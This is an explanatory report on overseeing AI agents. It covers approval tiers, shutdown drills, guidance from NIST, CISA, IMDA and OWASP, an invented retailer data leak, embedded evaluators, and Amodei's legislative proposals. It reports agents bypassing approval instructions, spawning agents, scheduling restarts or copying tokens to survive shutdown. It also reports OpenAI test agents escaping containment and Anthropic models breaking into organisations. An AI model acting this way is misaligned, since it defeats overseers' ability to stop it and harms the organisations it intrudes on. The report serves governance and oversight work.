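Human approval should be reserved for the few steps that could do serious harm, because reviewers miss a lot when requests are frequent. Dayos, a software company in IMDA's case studies, sorted its IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically check it. Its agent handles the easiest 60 per cent, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample. For another 30 per cent, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed repair. The agent does not touch the remaining 10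 per cent, which include changes to security settings.

IMDA advises companies to enforce approval through the system itself, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a written instruction to ask first. It also suggests measuring how often reviewers refuse requests, since a low rate may mean they approve without reading. Where harmful requests are rare, as at the architecture practice, the time reviewers take would be more informative, and IMDA suggests tracking that too.

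Someone must also be able to stop the agent, and should have practised doing it. Closing the program may not be enough, because the agent may have started other agents, scheduled a job that restarts it or copied its token elsewhere. A proper test includes cancelling the agent's credentials, checking that they no longer work and timing the process. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders took five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping the tests.

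### What the main documents ask for

NIST is still a long way from publishing a standard for agent identity. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked how companies could protect agents' logs from tampering and link each action to a person's authorisation. They received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since published a summary of the comments and blog posts such as Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). But in November it was still collecting comments and had not produced the practical guide it plans, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's own page. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which US agencies have begun to write in place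 of AI.)

The first phase of NIST's project covers only agents inside a company's own systems. It excludes agents that arrive from outside, like the assistant that removed a stranger from an Australian fitness class's waitlist. NIST acknowledges that outside agents are a harder case, because a business may be unable to tell a customer from an agent using the customer's password.

CISA and its partners are the most cautious, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. That would rule out several of the uses that Singapore's IMDA describes, including Terminal 3's payroll. IMDA accepts riskier uses if the controls are strong enough, so a company could follow all of IMDA's advice and still ignore the main recommendation from CISA and its partners.

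The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit, publishes a list of the ten main security risks in agent software. *OWASP ASI03*, by the security company PointGuard AI, explains identity and privilege abuse, which can occur when a powerful agent hands a task to a simpler one and passes on all its access. OWASP also recommends "least agency", which the security company Aikido describes as giving an agent only as much autonomy as it needs for safe, limited tasks. This differs from least privilege, which restricts what an agent can open, because it restricts what the agent may decide for itself.

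The advice most relevant to the Hugging Face break-in is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. Its ten practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. One is to verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents, which OpenAI failed to do adequately on 7 July. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. The leak at the architecture firm would not count, because an attacker planted the instruction.

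*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The practices ask developers to coordinate with affected parties and notify the government, but a developer can ignore them and stay silent without breaking any rule. The victim may not discover the intrusion on its own, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into did not.

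| Source | Audience | Identity and ownership | Approval and shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booth and colleagues at NIST | Companies that use agents | Asks how to link an agent's actions to a person | Asks how to handle approval and cancel an agent's keys |
| Australian Signals Directorate, with CISA and others | Developers, suppliers and users | A list of trusted agents, separate keys for each, and a policy on who is accountable | Approval for high-impact actions, and agents that stop and ask when uncertain |
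| IMDA | Companies that deploy agents | An identity tied to a person, department or supervising agent | Approval at important steps, audits of reviewers, and a way to take agents offline |
| OWASP | Software and security teams | Warns against shared or inherited access | As little autonomy as the task needs |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Developers of highly capable agents | Mainly concerned with incidents | Shutdown, preserved evidence, and a containment check before restarting |

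None of these documents is binding. Townsend (2026) describes the October practices as voluntary in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, and the law firm CMS calls Singapore's framework a best-practice guide in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. The EU AI Act is binding, but Medsker and Virmani write that a proposal called the Digital Omnibus has delayed its meaningful enforcement until 2027 or 2028.

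Voluntary advice can still gain legal weight. A customer can write it into a contract, an insurer can ask in a questionnaire whether a company follows it, and a court can treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done. A company that gives an agent administrator rights in 2027 will find it hard to argue that there was no published warning against doing so.

There seems to be no published evidence that following any of these documents reduces incidents. The results in IMDA's case studies are mostly savings, such as the $121,000 a year that Dayos cut from its licence costs. CISA and its partners concede that weaknesses in current testing methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. IBM's figures on breaches provide somewhat better support for access controls.

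### An invented example: 10,000 customer records

A furniture retailer wants an agent to answer questions about deliveries. For a two-week trial in March, a systems administrator connects it through her own account, because this takes five minutes and setting up a new account would take a week. The agent gets all her permissions, including the right to export the customer database. The trial goes well, and the head of customer service puts the agent on the public website without asking anyone to review its access. The operations director lets it send files without approval to speed up replies to customers.

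One night in June, a customer asks a retailer's AI agent why a sofa is late. The agent exports every recent delivery, with the names, addresses and phone numbers of 10,000 people, and attaches the file to its answer. No attacker is involved. The retailer's log lists the systems administrator, who was asleep, as the person who exported the records at 2.14 a.m.

| Decision | Who answers for it | Record that would prove it |
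|---|---|---|
| Connect the agent through an administrator's account | The systems administrator, and the head of IT if a separate account was too hard to get | The token's date and account, and the waiting times for new accounts |
| Make full inheritance of permissions the default | The software supplier | The default settings and setup instructions for that version |
| Put the agent on the public website without an access review | The head of customer service | The launch approval, or its absence |
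| Let the agent send files without approval | The operations director | The approval settings, with a history of who changed them |
| Leave the agent without an owner | The chief executive, who gave nobody the job of listing agents | The list of agents, or evidence that none existed |

The systems administrator made her decision for a trial that was supposed to last two weeks, but she is the easiest person to blame because hers is the only name in the log. If her token had expired after 14 days, the agent would have stopped working, and somebody would have had to decide what access it needed on the public website.

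IMDA's rule of thumb is that nobody should give an agent more access than they have themselves. The retailer followed this rule, because its administrator had every access right the agent used. Least privilege would have helped much more. If the agent could have opened only the records of the customer it was talking to, the same mistake would have shown that customer only their own details.

A missing record is useful evidence only if the company had a rule requiring it. If the retailer requires a signed approval before every launch, a missing approval shows that the head of customer service skipped a step. Without such a rule, the head of customer service can reasonably say that nobody asked for one, and responsibility moves up to whoever should have written the rule. The retailer answers to the 10,000 customers as a company, so they do not need to work out which employee was responsible.

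### Who may switch an agent off, and what else stops

The retailer's quickest way to follow Anscombe's advice and switch the agent off is to disable the systems administrator's account. That would lock her out during an emergency and stop every other program that relies on her account, such as the nightly stock update. If the agent had its own identity, the retailer could stop only the agent.

The agent's work would still stop. Suppose it answers 600 questions a day, and the three remaining customer service staff can answer 60 each. Without the agent, the retailer would fall behind by 420 questions a day, or 2,100 in a five-day week. IMDA warns that employees may also forget how to do a job by hand, because agents take over the simple tasks that new staff learn from. A company that depends heavily on an agent therefore has more reason to keep it running despite doubts about it.

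A partial shutdown is sometimes enough. The retailer could block exports and attachments but let the agent keep answering simple questions. CISA and its partners recommend designing agents so that some functions survive when others fail, and keeping an earlier version to go back to. But a partial shutdown is safe only if staff know which function caused the problem. On 5 July, OpenAI took Artifactory offline, thinking it had found the cause, but agents got out again within hours of the restart.

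The person who notices the trouble may not have the authority to stop the agent. Advice published by New Business, a UK business site, recommends that before connecting an agent to real systems, companies decide who can stop it and ensure those people are "empowered and incentivised to intervene". The incentive is easy to overlook, but an employee who stops the retailer's agent over a false alarm will have to explain 420 unanswered customers the next day, while one who lets it run can say the signs were unclear. OpenAI's new rule for unresolved alerts makes pausing the expected choice. The retailer could copy it and promise not to punish anyone for a false alarm.

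Switching an agent off does not undo what it has done. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended that people be able to review an agent's actions and reverse them where necessary. The retailer, however, can only ask its customer to delete the file. A hasty shutdown can also destroy evidence, as OpenAI's rebuild of Artifactory might have done if the company had not kept the old server's storage. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore have good reason to list preserving evidence alongside shutdown.

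Anscombe's advice is sound when an agent is doing damage, and delay is usually worse than a backlog of work. But it works best for a company that has already given the agent its own identity, authorized someone to stop it and kept enough staff to do its work. A company that has done none of this may need hours to follow it.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The retailer can investigate its own decisions, but it cannot see how a developer trained or tested the model. Two developers have begun to let outsiders examine this. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

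OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners inside large banks. The comparison is generous, because bank examiners work for regulators that can order a bank to change what it does. METR cannot give Anthropic such orders, and its staff are there by agreement.

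Long-term access should still produce better evidence than the brief outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which did not cover how OpenAI's staff responded. Evaluators already inside the company on 7 July could have asked who approved the restart while people still remembered. Whether OpenAI's new assessors may ask such questions depends on the scope of their agreements.

The limits on publication matter most when the question is who was accountable, because a company could treat internal messages and the names of decision-makers as confidential, and outsiders need both to answer it. Anthropic's promise of narrow redactions is better in this respect, if the company keeps it. Delays can also make a report less useful, since a warning about a model helps customers less once they have installed it.

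METR is in a delicate position because it works inside both companies and needs them to keep inviting it. A similar concern influenced some of the editing in the Hugging Face investigation. Evaluators with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's objection

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require such access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei outlined legislation for the companies that build the most advanced models. It would include:

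- mandatory risk assessments
- testing by outsiders
- evaluators inside the companies
- a government power to block risky training
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one

Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development. When he called for a slowdown in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him.

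Some of these measures would have been more useful than others in July. A required risk assessment for the restarted test would have given investigators a document to examine, and evaluators inside OpenAI might have challenged it. The power to block training is less clearly relevant because the break-in happened during a test. Still, a regulator that knew about the escapes in May might have stopped OpenAI from training its next model in the same environment. The waiting period addresses the separate danger that AI could speed up its own development faster than people can check the results. None of the measures would by itself compensate a company like Hugging Face.

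David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes an industry shaping regulation to suit itself, for instance by supporting rules that established companies can afford but newcomers cannot. Anthropic and OpenAI already give evaluators access, so a law requiring this would add little to their costs but might be expensive for a competitor. A power to block training could also hold back American open-weight models, which Cairncross wants the rest of the world to adopt.

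Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to examine the details of any bill, but it does not show that the measures would fail. Congress could apply them only to companies that spend very large sums on training, and could let a public body choose the evaluators so that neither Anthropic nor its competitors could pick their own. Without a law, each developer decides how much outsiders may see and can withdraw their access when an agreement ends.
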